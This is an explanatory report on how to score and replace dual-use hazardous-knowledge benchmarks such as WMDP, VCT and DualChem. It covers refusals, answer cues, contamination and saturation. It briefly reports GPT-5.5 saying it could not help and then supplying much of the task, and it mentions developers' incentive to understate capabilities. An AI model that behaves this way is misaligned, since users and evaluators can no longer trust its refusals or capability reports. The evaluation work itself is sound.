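### Counting refusals

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions, answers 45 correctly and gets 15 wrong. An evaluator who counts refusals as wrong answers reports 45%. One who leaves them out divides 45 by the 60 questions the model answered and reports 75%.

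The 45% estimates how often this version of the model would answer questions like these correctly. It depends on both knowledge and willingness to answer, so it could change quickly if the company adjusted its filters. The 75% measures how accurate the model is when it does answer. Neither figure measures how much the model knows about all 100 questions. That figure would be 85% if the model knew every answer it withheld, and 45% if it knew none of them and would have picked wrongly each time.

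Leaving out refusals is the better rule for a knowledge test, but it works well only when there are few of them. Models are more likely to refuse the most hazardous questions, which may be harder than the rest or about different subjects. SecureBio found an extreme case when it tested GPT-5.5 on human pathogens. Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it had refused more than 90% of the test. It may have been the more knowledgeable model, or it may have answered only the easy questions. SecureBio marks such results on its charts with a warning sign. Comparing the models only on questions both answered would be fairer, but very imprecise with so few questions left.

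Refusals also distort the correction for guessing, which works only if the model picks an option for every question. A refusal scores zero, a quarter of a point less than a guess scores on average. Applying the formula to the 45% gives 27%, which is too low even for the questions the model answered. The formula makes sense only for the 75%, which becomes 67%. For the same reason, a raw score well below 25% is often a sign that someone counted refusals as errors.

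Scorers face the same choice when a second model helps with some of the tasks. Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on 262 tasks from a benchmark called SRE Bench, and a weaker Claude model assisted on 195 of them. The score was 22.90% (60 successes) with the assisted tasks included and 10.69% (28 successes) when every assisted task counted as a failure. Fable 5.1 therefore succeeded on 28 of the 67 tasks it completed without assistance, or 42%. The same run could support a success rate of 11% or 42%, depending on whether the assisted tasks are counted as failures or left out. The higher rate is closer to a measure of the model's own ability, but only on the tasks that its filters let through.

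Evaluators can avoid much of this confusion by publishing the number of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, so that readers can apply whichever scoring rule suits their purpose. It also helps to count refusals by the model separately from blocks by a filter, as SecureBio does. A filter stays on the company's servers, so a block doesn't show how the model would behave if someone obtained its weights.

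The evaluator still has to decide what counts as a refusal. On some of SecureBio's multi-step biology tasks, GPT-5.5 said that it could not help, proposed a safer alternative, and then supplied much of what the original task had asked for. On one task, every run contained a refusal, yet the model still earned marks. SecureBio's corrected score excluded any run containing a refusal, so that task had no runs left to score. Counting all the runs gave the model credit for the answers it supplied after refusing, which matter more than the refusals to a reader worried about misuse.

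## Checking for answers that need no knowledge

Even in a careful test run, a model can answer WMDP questions correctly without the knowledge they are meant to measure. The wording of the options may give the answer away, or the model may have seen the questions and answers during training. Evaluators can check for both. In the biology questions, the wording gives away so many answers that a raw score is weaker evidence of knowledge than it appears.

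### Cues in the answer options

Suppose three of the options in the quiz question about flat beer were "dark malt", "late labelling" and "the wrong glass", and the fourth was "the brewer did not add the small amount of sugar that yeast turns into gas inside the sealed bottle". Someone who has never brewed could pick the fourth option, which is correct, because it is the longest. Writers often need extra words to make a right answer strictly accurate, and may take less care with the wrong ones. Researchers call a giveaway like this a shortcut.

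In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in the 1,273 biology questions of the revised WMDP. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for chance. A language model the team trained on ordinary, unfiltered text scored 52.8%, only about seven points higher than the longest-answer rule. So 25% is the wrong baseline for a model that knows nothing hazardous but is good at taking tests.

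The team then showed three open-weight models the answer options without the questions, which is known as a choices-only test. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right answer 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three were right on the same 405 questions. If they had guessed blindly and independently, the expected number would have been

$$1273 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 \approx 20.$$

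The models were not guessing blindly, so a fairer comparison uses their actual accuracies. If each model's correct answers had been independent of the others', all three would have been right on about $1273 \times 0.547 \times 0.514 \times 0.501 \approx 179$ questions. The actual number is more than twice as high, so the models tended to get the same questions right. The options in those questions must contain something that all three could use.

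*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that can find the answer from the choices alone may still use the question when it is given one. Choices-only accuracy therefore shows how many items a model could get right without the question, but it may get fewer right that way when it takes the full test.

### Two repairs to the biology questions

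To repair the benchmark, O'Brien and colleagues first dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered from the options alone. This left 868 questions, which they call the robust set. The table shows how the model trained on unfiltered text did on each part. The last column uses the correction for guessing from the previous section.

| Biology questions | Number | Answered correctly | Score | Corrected for guessing |
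|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut questions | 405 | 297 | 73.3% | 64% |
| Robust set | 868 | 375 | 43.2% | 24% |
| All | 1,273 | 672 | 52.8% | 37% |

The overall score is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of questions:

$$\frac{405}{1273}\times 73.3\% + \frac{868}{1273}\times 43.2\% = 23.3\% + 29.5\% = 52.8\%.$$

The shortcut questions make up less than a third of the test but account for 44% of the model's right answers. Without them, its corrected score falls from 37% to 24%.

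Some of the 405 questions may simply be easy, and a model that knows the subject would use that knowledge to get them right, so 43.2% should not be treated as the model's true score. The robust set is harder as well as less open to shortcuts, so evaluators should compare a robust score only with other robust scores.

The robust set may also still contain cues. By calculation from the published figures, the three screening models answered about 34%, 29% and 27% of its 868 questions correctly from the options alone. That is close to chance, but partly because the team removed the questions on which these models had succeeded. Another model might find cues that they missed, as happened with GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the common-sense test HellaSwag. GoldenSwag had seemed more resistant than HellaSwag when researchers only prompted models with the options. But when Chandak and colleagues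 trained a small model to pick answers from the options alone, it scored 93% on new GoldenSwag questions, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

Evaluators who build a set like this should screen questions with models other than the one they are testing, as O'Brien and colleagues did. If they screen with the tested model, they remove questions it happened to guess correctly and keep those it guessed wrong, which biases its score downward.

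The second repair, cloze scoring, keeps the options apart. The evaluator's software gives the model the question followed by one candidate answer and records how probable the model finds that answer's wording. It does this for each of the four answers and picks the most probable one. If an answer $a$ consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$ and $q$ is the question, its score is

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

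Each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so without the division by $m$ the method would favour short answers. Each option is scored separately, so the model can't compare them to pick the longest or the odd one out, though random guessing still scores about 25%.

Cloze scoring doesn't work for questions such as "Which of these is the most common?" or those with "all of the above" among the answers. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 such questions and dropped them, leaving 1,076. Like scoring by answer letter, cloze scoring requires the model's probabilities and doesn't let the model reason before answering.

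Test writers can also revise the questions, as in VCT-v2, a version of the Virology Capabilities Test meant to resist shortcuts. Revision needs care because it can introduce new errors. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to correct writing errors in a general-knowledge test, and 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new error.

The multiple-choice format can also lower a model's score if the model was trained on few questions of that kind. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by further training two of their models on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples from other subjects. Each gained only about two points on the robust set, so unfamiliarity with the format had not lowered their scores much.

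### Questions the model has already seen

Evaluators have to check each new model for contamination because it is a fault in that model's training data, unlike shortcuts, which are faults in the questions that any model can use.

Published questions can reach a training set in many ways. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, traced a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering section to an educational website that had posted the questions with answers and explanations. Researchers also print sample questions in their papers, as O'Brien and colleagues did with WMDP. Developers can delete exact copies before training, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that this leaves paraphrases, discussions of the answers, and training text that another model generated after exposure to the questions.

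The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Few outsiders can do this, because most developers keep their data private. *Gaperon* had access to the data, but its search missed copies with different formatting and flagged some questions whose wording was too generic for a match to prove copying. Outsiders can search the web instead. The *BenchMarker* software searches for each question and has a language model judge whether the results contain it. Human checkers confirmed 86% of the matches it reported, but they also found many that it had missed. Finding a question on the web also doesn't prove that a given model trained on it.

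Another check is to see whether the model can recite the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes giving pretrained models a few test questions and letting them keep writing. Some then produced other questions from the same test, with their options and answers. A model is very unlikely to do this unless it was trained on the test, but failing proves little, because a model may recognise text that it can't recite.

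*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recalculates the score with every leaked question marked wrong. If a model got 700 of 1,000 questions right, including all 200 that had leaked, its score would fall from 70% to 50%. The rule is deliberately harsh, because the model might have known some of those answers anyway. Leaving out the leaked questions instead gives 500 out of 800, or 62.5%, which is a better estimate of what the model knows if the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest.

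A choices-only test can also point to contamination, because a model that has memorised a question may recognise its options. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) consider memorisation the main reason that models succeed without the question. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on the test questions from 15 MMLU subjects. Its choices-only accuracy in those subjects rose from 30.8% to 63.1%. In 15 other subjects, whose questions were not used in this training, it rose only from 27.7% to 36.5%.

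This shows that contamination can help a model pick the right answer from the choices alone, but not that it did so in WMDP. Llama 3.3, which did best of the three models in O'Brien and colleagues' choices-only test, almost certainly relied on something other than memory of WMDP. Its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP's release, which is why the team included it.

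Cao and colleagues also built a detector for contaminated questions. It shows the model a question's options without the question, in four shuffled orders, and flags the question if the model picks the right answer at least twice. In their trial, the detector flagged 85% of the contaminated questions, and 76% of the questions it flagged were contaminated. But all the contaminated questions came from HellaSwag and all the clean ones from MMLU, so the detector may partly have been distinguishing between the two benchmarks. On WMDP, it would probably flag many of the 405 shortcut questions whether or not the model had seen them.

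In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal's *From Small to Large* tried a more demanding version on medical exams. They showed twelve models only the answer options for 2,576 questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstruction tested the same knowledge as the original. The two best models succeeded on 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and the weakest on 9.3%. On the ordinary multiple-choice test, the models correctly answered an average of 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others.

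Judging by the study's controls, the best models probably inferred most of the questions they reconstructed, rather than having memorised a quarter of the exam. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave the models the first half of 180 questions and asked for the rest, naming the exam only some of the time. Naming it made no difference on average, and only 14 of 4,320 completions came close to the original wording. Two AI raters also examined 120 of the successful reconstructions. They judged that a model could have inferred 107 of them from the options and textbook knowledge, and found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This second control is weaker, because the models had been instructed not to invent details about patients. The 7.4-point gap in accuracy may just mean that some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

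### When a model infers the missing question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue that success on a choices-only test isn't always a sign of a bad question, because models may be able to infer the question from its options. The paper was published in 2026 at ACL, a major conference on language processing.

A brewer who sees four options about sugar, glasses, malt and labels, but not the question, might guess that the question is about flat beer and choose the sugar. Guessing this way takes knowledge of brewing, unlike picking the longest option.

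Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave twelve models only the options from three general tests and studied the reasoning that some of them wrote before answering. Some of this reasoning was shallow, such as choosing the one item that didn't belong in a kitchen. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the question. On ARC, a school science test, when a model proposed a question and then chose the right answer, its question matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Shallow reasoning was more common among the wrong answers.

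This is good but not conclusive evidence that choices-only accuracy overstates the number of faulty questions. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the team could not rule out that the models had seen the tests. *BenchMarker* applied the idea by counting a question as faulty only if models answered it correctly from the options alone and were wrong about what the question was. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of questions counted as faulty from 83% to 6%.

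O'Brien and colleagues did not sort WMDP's 405 shortcut questions in this way, but they did train two models on data with most text about dangerous biology filtered out. These models scored 49.1% and 56.8% on the shortcut questions, far above chance, so a model can get many of them right with little specialised knowledge. But the model trained on unfiltered text scored 73.3%, so the removed text helps with these questions too. Filtering lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on the shortcut questions and by only about nine on the robust set. An evaluator who drops the shortcut questions therefore loses some evidence of what a model knows.

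Even reasonable inference is a problem for WMDP, though, because the benchmark is meant to be a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A biology student might reject three options because they contradict a textbook, and so correctly answer a question about enhanced pathogens without knowing anything about enhancing them. The student would deserve the mark on a general biology exam, but on WMDP it would make them look more dangerous than they are. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger's argument is a reason not to accuse a model of cheating when it reasons this way, but it doesn't make WMDP a better proxy.

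### Asking for the answer in the model's own words

The surest way to eliminate cues in the answer options is to leave the options out. In what Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, a model answers the question in its own words, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer. This check requires no knowledge of the subject, so it is much easier than judging an answer without a reference.

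Chandak and colleagues tested several ways of scoring a model on mathematics problems, where software can check a written answer exactly. They measured each method's agreement with the software on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Answer matching, in which a grader model compares the written answer with a reference answer, scored 0.97 even with a very small grader. Multiple choice scored 0.26 and cloze scoring only 0.07. A much larger grader that judged answers without a reference scored 0.72. Most of the errors under multiple choice came from giving the model credit for problems it could not solve without the options.

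The result for cloze scoring gives reason for caution about O'Brien and colleagues' second repair. Cloze scoring doesn't let a model work through a mathematics problem, so the method probably works better for biology facts. Even so, a low cloze score alone is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge.

Scores usually fall sharply when the answer options are removed. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, average accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lost guesses explain only a little of this drop, since correcting the multiple-choice score for guessing lowers it to about 76%. Some of the remaining gap arises because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Some may also come from questions that make little sense without their options, since Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and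 had a single right answer, which removed more than half of the questions from two well-known tests.

Grading answers with a language model is cheap. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $105 for Claude Sonnet 5 to grade more than 60,000 free-text answers and reconstructions, less than a fifth of a cent each. At that rate, grading one model's answers to all of WMDP's biology questions would cost about two dollars. An outside expert who reviewed 50 of the free-text grades agreed with 49. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching doesn't have to cost more than multiple choice overall, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider.

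Preparing the questions takes more work. Someone has to find the ones that make sense only with their answer options, then drop or rewrite them. An expert should check that each rewritten question still has one right answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes a free-text version of WMDP made by rewriting such questions to stand alone. As its title suggests, a model that would give a letter may refuse to write out the same answer, so evaluators need to count refusals separately here too.

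The grader might also wrongly accept a vague answer or a list of several possible ones. Chandak and colleagues did not test for this, but they suggest reporting a multiple-choice score alongside the free-text score. A model that does well only in free text would then look suspicious.

### Which checks to run, and in what order

An evaluator trying to explain a WMDP score can start with the checks that take the least work and stop once they understand the score well enough to make their decision.

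1. Score some rules that need no knowledge, such as always picking the longest option or always picking C. If a rule does much better than 25%, report its score next to the model's. A model that barely beats the rule has shown little knowledge.

2. Give the model the options without the questions. A result near 25% means that this model, prompted this way, found few usable cues, so they probably explain little of its full score. A high result has several possible causes, and the next two checks help to separate them.

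3. Ask the model to write down the question it thinks the options belong to. If it picks the right answer but proposes an unrelated question, it probably used a shortcut. If its question matches the real one, it either inferred the question or remembered it.

4. Look for contamination by searching for the questions online and asking the model to continue the test from a few examples. If it reproduces unseen questions nearly word for word, leave them out and recalculate the score. If it doesn't, contamination is less likely but still possible, especially from paraphrases.

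5. Report the score on the 868 robust questions as well as on the full set. If the robust score is also well above 25%, cues that the screening models could use are not the whole explanation. If it is close to 25%, the full score is poor evidence of specialised knowledge.

6. Rewrite a sample of questions to stand alone and have the model answer in its own words. Correct answers, if the model has not seen the questions before, are the best evidence in this list that it has the knowledge. A wrong answer may mean that the model can only recognise the right one, or that the rewritten question is ambiguous. Have an expert read a few dozen of the wrong answers to find out which.

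## Replacing tests that have become too easy

An evaluator who runs all of these checks may still learn little from a WMDP score, because the strongest models now score about the same. OpenAI's GPT-4 got about 82% on the biology questions in March 2024, when WMDP came out, so models had little room to improve on that part of the test from the start.

The later scores in the table come from the companies that built the models. Amazon's scores are from *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The Grok scores are from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. SpaceXAI is xAI's new name.

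| Model | Date of score | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2024 | 81.6% | 59.7% | 51.8% |
| Nova Premier | 2025 | 84% | 66% | – |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | January 2026 | 82% | 71% | – |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% |
| Human baseline | – | 61% | 43% | – |

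GPT-4 answered the first release of the questions, so its row is only roughly comparable with the others. xAI's card gives no source for the human scores, but they probably come from a 2025 study by Dev and colleagues, which *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) used for the same purpose. xAI warns that such baselines probably understate what experts can do on questions close to their own work. Even so, GPT-4 was already about 20 points ahead of the human baseline in biology and 17 ahead in chemistry.

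### Why scores bunch up near the top

A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between models. Grok 4.6 scored lower than the older Grok 4.20 on all three parts of WMDP. But xAI reported that Grok 4.6 scored 67% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a harder set of laboratory questions, while Grok 4.20 scored 54%. An evaluator who looked only at WMDP would have seen no sign of progress, though xAI may have changed its test settings between the two releases.

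Many differences between top scores are small enough to be due to chance. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 are 0.9 points apart in biology, or about 11 questions out of 1,273. Treating the two runs as independent gives that difference a standard error of 1.2 points. Models from different developers can be just as close. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists Llama 4 Maverick at 86.4% in biology and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 86.3%.

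Faulty questions also keep the highest score a model can earn through knowledge alone below 100%. If the answer key were wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that knew the whole subject would score about 95%, and a model at 91% could gain only about four more points by learning more. A score well above 95% would then be a reason to suspect that the model had memorised the answer key, including its mistakes.

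A saturated test gives little warning when models improve. Exam designers can show why with item response theory, which relates the probability of a right answer to the candidate's ability, $\theta$, and the question's difficulty, $b$. A simple version for four-choice questions is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 62.5% of such questions right. If its ability rises by one unit, its score rises by 17 points, to about 80%. But if a model starts three units above the difficulty, the same improvement raises its score only from 96.4% to 98.7%.

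Ellison and colleagues applied item response theory to dual-use biology benchmarks. They found that a group of harder tasks still distinguishes between models, and that recent models have made most of their gains on those tasks. The team has theoretical reasons to think these tasks are relevant to real-world risk. A test made up mostly of easy questions would miss much of the recent progress.

Saturation is a problem only for high scores. Ho and Berg consider a low score on these benchmarks a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but a high score highly ambiguous. Unlearning researchers can therefore keep using WMDP, since they want to know how far unlearning lowers a model's score.

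### Questions about experiments that go wrong

Most of the replacement tests in biology cover laboratory problems. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broad set of multiple-choice questions about biology research. Each question in its ProtocolQA part presents a published laboratory procedure with an error planted in it, and the model must choose the correction that would make the procedure work. Other parts cover biological sequences, scientific figures and multi-step gene-cloning problems.

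Grok 4.20 scored 79% on ProtocolQA, the same as the human baseline. It scored 66% on the questions about figures, where people scored 77%, and 67% on cloning, where people scored 60%. (xAI wrote that the model did worse than people on cloning, but its table shows the opposite.) Grok 4.6 scored 80.7% on LAB-Bench's practical questions, up from 71.1% for Grok 4.5, a change that did not show up in the WMDP biology scores.

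Ho and Berg doubt that ProtocolQA is a good guide to risk. Planted errors may not resemble the ones people make, and an attacker could look up the correct published procedure.

BioLP-bench, by Igor Ivanov, also requires models to find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures, but in their own words. A language model grades the answers against a rubric. Nova Premier scored 23% on it and 48% on ProtocolQA, while its predecessor, Nova Pro, scored 10% and 34%. On WMDP the newer model gained only two or three points. A score of 23% leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but Krishna and colleagues gave no human score for BioLP-bench, so it doesn't show how the model compares with a biologist. The test's 800 samples come from only 11 procedures. A model that knows one procedure well may do well on dozens of related samples, so the score is less precise than one from 800 independent samples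 would be.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is more specialised. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. SecureBio reviewed and edited the questions, tried them on non-experts and kept 322, of which 221 include an image. The writers aimed for questions whose answers people could not find online, and many depend on tacit knowledge.

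In VCT's recommended format, each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. With $n$ statements there are $2^n$ possible selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten, far below WMDP's 25%.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions only in their own specialities. Their score is low partly because a question counts as right only if the candidate judges every statement in it correctly. If a candidate judges each of six statements correctly with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is $r^6$. The experts' 22% then corresponds to judging 78% of statements correctly, and the roughly 61% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra corresponds to 92%. The model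 is well ahead of the experts on this test, but scoring nearly three times as high doesn't mean it knows three times as much virology.

Models quickly passed the experts. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o had already matched the median virologist. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models on eight biology tests, ten times each. Justen found that between November 2022 and April 2025, the top score on the text-only VCT questions rose more than fourfold and WMDP biology showed signs of saturation.

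The VCT was not yet saturated when models passed the expert baseline. Anthropic called it saturated in 2025 because its model had beaten that baseline, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's score has since confirmed that there was room to improve. Nobody knows exactly how much room is left, because some questions are so specialised that even experts may disagree about the answers.

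SecureBio's revised test, VCT-v2, has 279 questions designed to be harder to answer using shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original and the revision, so shortcuts probably explain little of its original score. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions in VCT-v2, and GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, the highest of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested.

### Newer tests of knowledge and willingness

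SecureBio has also written three private tests, which its *2025 in Review* describes as going beyond textbook knowledge. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. Both use the VCT's select-all format. World-Class Biology (WCB) covers rare expert knowledge. The model being tested writes free-text answers to research scenarios, and in Reflection AI's runs three language models voted on whether each answer met an expert's rubric.

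Results on these tests were mixed for GPT-6.2 Astra, which did slightly better than earlier models on the HPCT but worse on the MBCT and WCB. SecureBio concluded that the model's biological capabilities showed no distinct step change.

In chemistry, the main new test is DualChem, the set of 600 dual-use questions from Scale AI and NIST. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, which cover subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the best model scored about 67%, against an average of about 50%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and 48% with a model's help. Even with help, they scored lower than the best model did alone, so they may have had a weaker model or rejected some of its correct answers.

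DualChem also measures models' willingness to answer. The models answered most of the questions they had recognised as risky. When Scale had them rate how dual-use a scenario was, their ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that recognises sensitive subjects will refuse the right requests.

The table lists the main replacements, along with SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER. SecureBio says the human figures for the MBCT, HPCT and WCB are higher than the median or mean expert's score.

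| Test | Mainly tests | Questions | Human score | Recent high or latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (LAB-Bench) | Troubleshooting | 108, multiple choice | 79% | 79% (Grok 4.20) |
| BioLP-bench | Troubleshooting | 800 samples, free text | – | 23% (Nova Premier) |
| VCT | Troubleshooting | 322, select all | 22% | About 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| VCT-v2 | Troubleshooting | 279, select all | 21% (text only) | About 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
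| MBCT | Knowledge and troubleshooting | 200, select all | 33% | 59% (Kimi K3) |
| HPCT | Knowledge and troubleshooting | 100, select all | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| WCB | Rare knowledge and reasoning | 96, free text | 14% | 48% (Kimi K3) |
| DualChem | Knowledge and willingness | 600 | 32% | About 67% (best model) |
| BioTIER | Willingness | 398 prompts to refuse, 144 to answer | – | 77% of the first group refused (Muse Glimmer) |

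The scores for the MBCT, HPCT, WCB and BioTIER come from Reflection AI's comparison of open-weight models, so closed models may do better.

Even the troubleshooting tests measure what a model can work out on paper. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes ABC-Bench, a test SecureBio built to measure how well models do practical tasks, such as designing DNA fragments or writing code for a laboratory robot. Practical tasks can become too easy as well. Three of the 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison succeeded on every scored attempt at the fragment-design task.

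### Epoch AI's review and what has changed since

The research group Epoch AI published Ho and Berg's review of biological testing in June 2025. They looked at eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common of these sets were WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench and the VCT.

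Ho and Berg thought many WMDP questions resembled science quiz questions, possibly because the benchmark was designed for unlearning. They considered the VCT substantially more informative because it tests practical know-how relevant to creating pathogens. They still did not treat a high VCT score as proof of uplift.

Ho and Berg found private tests hard to judge. In one trial, Anthropic would have counted a fivefold improvement on a baseline of 25% as a significant additional risk. Taken literally, that is a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. Developers have good reason to keep dangerous questions secret, but they could safely publish the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg also pointed out that companies have an incentive to test too little or understate their models' capabilities, since a worrying result brings extra safety work.

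Later scores have supported Ho and Berg's judgement of WMDP. SpaceXAI nevertheless describes the benchmark's questions as "operationally sensitive", although Li and colleagues had removed the ones their reviewers considered sensitive. Ho and Berg were also right that models still had room to improve on the VCT, but they were too quick to call LAB-Bench largely saturated, because Grok models have since made large gains on it.

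Other findings are out of date. In 2025 Ho and Berg could find no published biological test results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. xAI now publishes such results, and outsiders can test open-weight models themselves, as Reflection AI did with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Ho and Berg also complained that readers could rarely compare one company's model with another's except on saturated tests. In June 2026 SecureBio launched a public dashboard with scores for models from nine companies, all tested under the same settings.

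The complaint about private tests still applies. SpaceXAI reports that accuracy on its internal "Biosecurity VCT" rose from 44.1% for Grok 4.5 to 47.8% for Grok 4.6. The company combines questions the model should answer and questions it should refuse into one score, so a reader can't tell whether the newer model knows more or has become better at refusing. Ho and Berg's other main request was for laboratory trials with people, and researchers have since run some.

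### Chemistry and cybersecurity

Chemistry scores on WMDP have risen as biology scores did, but later. GPT-4 had 40 points left to gain in 2024, and Grok 4.20 had 10 left two years later. Open-weight models are further from the ceiling, scoring 58.6% to 78.2% in Reflection AI's tests. But Reflection AI counted the most probable answer letter as each model's answer, and some of the models might do better if they could reason first.

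The cybersecurity scores rose the most, from 52% to 91%. Evaluators in this field had less need for a new set of questions, because they can test the dangerous ability directly. They put a model on an isolated computer with a vulnerable program, let it attack the program, and have software check whether the attack worked. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen is far slower and more dangerous.

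Knowledge scores are also a poor guide to practical hacking ability. Krishna and colleagues found that Nova Premier knew more about security than Nova Pro but did not solve a larger share of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. This result partly reflects Amazon's safeguards, because its filters stopped Nova Premier partway through at least one challenge. SpaceXAI tested its models without production safeguards and still found a larger gain in knowledge than in practical skill. Grok 4.6 beat Grok 4.5 by 6.9 points on WMDP cybersecurity, but by only 0.7 points on CyberGym, where models reproduce known software flaws, and by 4.6 points on CVE-Bench, where they attack web applications.

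Practical tests have started to become too easy too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench. The security company Irregular now also tests models on real products. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in widely used software and mobile devices. Real software is unlikely to run out of flaws soon, so this kind of test has no obvious ceiling. But vendors fix the flaws that models find, so it is hard to give a later model exactly the same test.

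### Choosing a replacement

Before adopting a new test, an evaluator should look for questions that no current model gets right. Some will be hard, and others will have the wrong answer in the key. If experts check a sample of them, the evaluator can estimate the highest score a model could get by answering every question correctly, and how soon models may reach it.

The test also needs enough questions to distinguish between models. The 13 open-weight models scored between 48.3% and 61% on the HPCT. If the test had 100 questions and an evaluator had only the overall scores, a simple comparison at the 95% confidence level could not distinguish the highest-scoring model from the lowest, because they are 12.7 points apart and the comparison would require a gap of nearly 14. Detecting a five-point difference between two models near 50% would take about 770 questions.

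A human baseline is useful only if readers know who took the test and under what conditions. Virologists who answer questions in their own speciality with internet access set a very different standard from biology graduates working from memory. An evaluator judging the risk of misuse may want both baselines, since a model that scores below a specialist could still answer far more questions correctly than a likely attacker could.

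Free-text answers can reveal weaknesses that multiple-choice tests miss, such as omissions. Amazon's contractor Nemesys Insights had three experts grade Nova Premier's answers to biology prompts. Krishna and colleagues report that the answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness.

If the questions have to stay private, someone other than the developer should run the test and publish its size, format, marking rule and human baseline. Knowledge and refusal should be scored separately.

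Finally, evaluators should start using the new test before the old one is saturated, and run both on the same models for a while, including some older ones. Otherwise, if scores drop from 90% on the old test to 50% on the new one, evaluators can't tell how much of the change comes from the models and how much from the questions. SecureBio's dashboard addresses this problem with an index that combines results from several tests on one scale, so the record can continue as individual tests become too easy.

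## Tracing how a model acquired the knowledge

A harder test can show that one model has more knowledge than another, but not where either model got it. Developers need to find the source if they want their next model to have less of it. For example, leaving virology papers out of the training data doesn't stop a model from using a paper it finds with a search tool.

### Five routes to the same answer

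Suppose the supermarket's model tells a customer to add sugar when bottling beer. It may have learned this from a brewing forum during pretraining, or from brewing manuals its developer added near the end of training, when many developers switch to a smaller and more specialised collection of text. It may have learned it later, when someone fine-tuned the finished model on recipes. It may have just read the answer on a web page that its search tool found. Or it may never have read the answer, and instead worked it out from the harmless facts that yeast turns sugar into gas and that a sealed bottle keeps the gas in.

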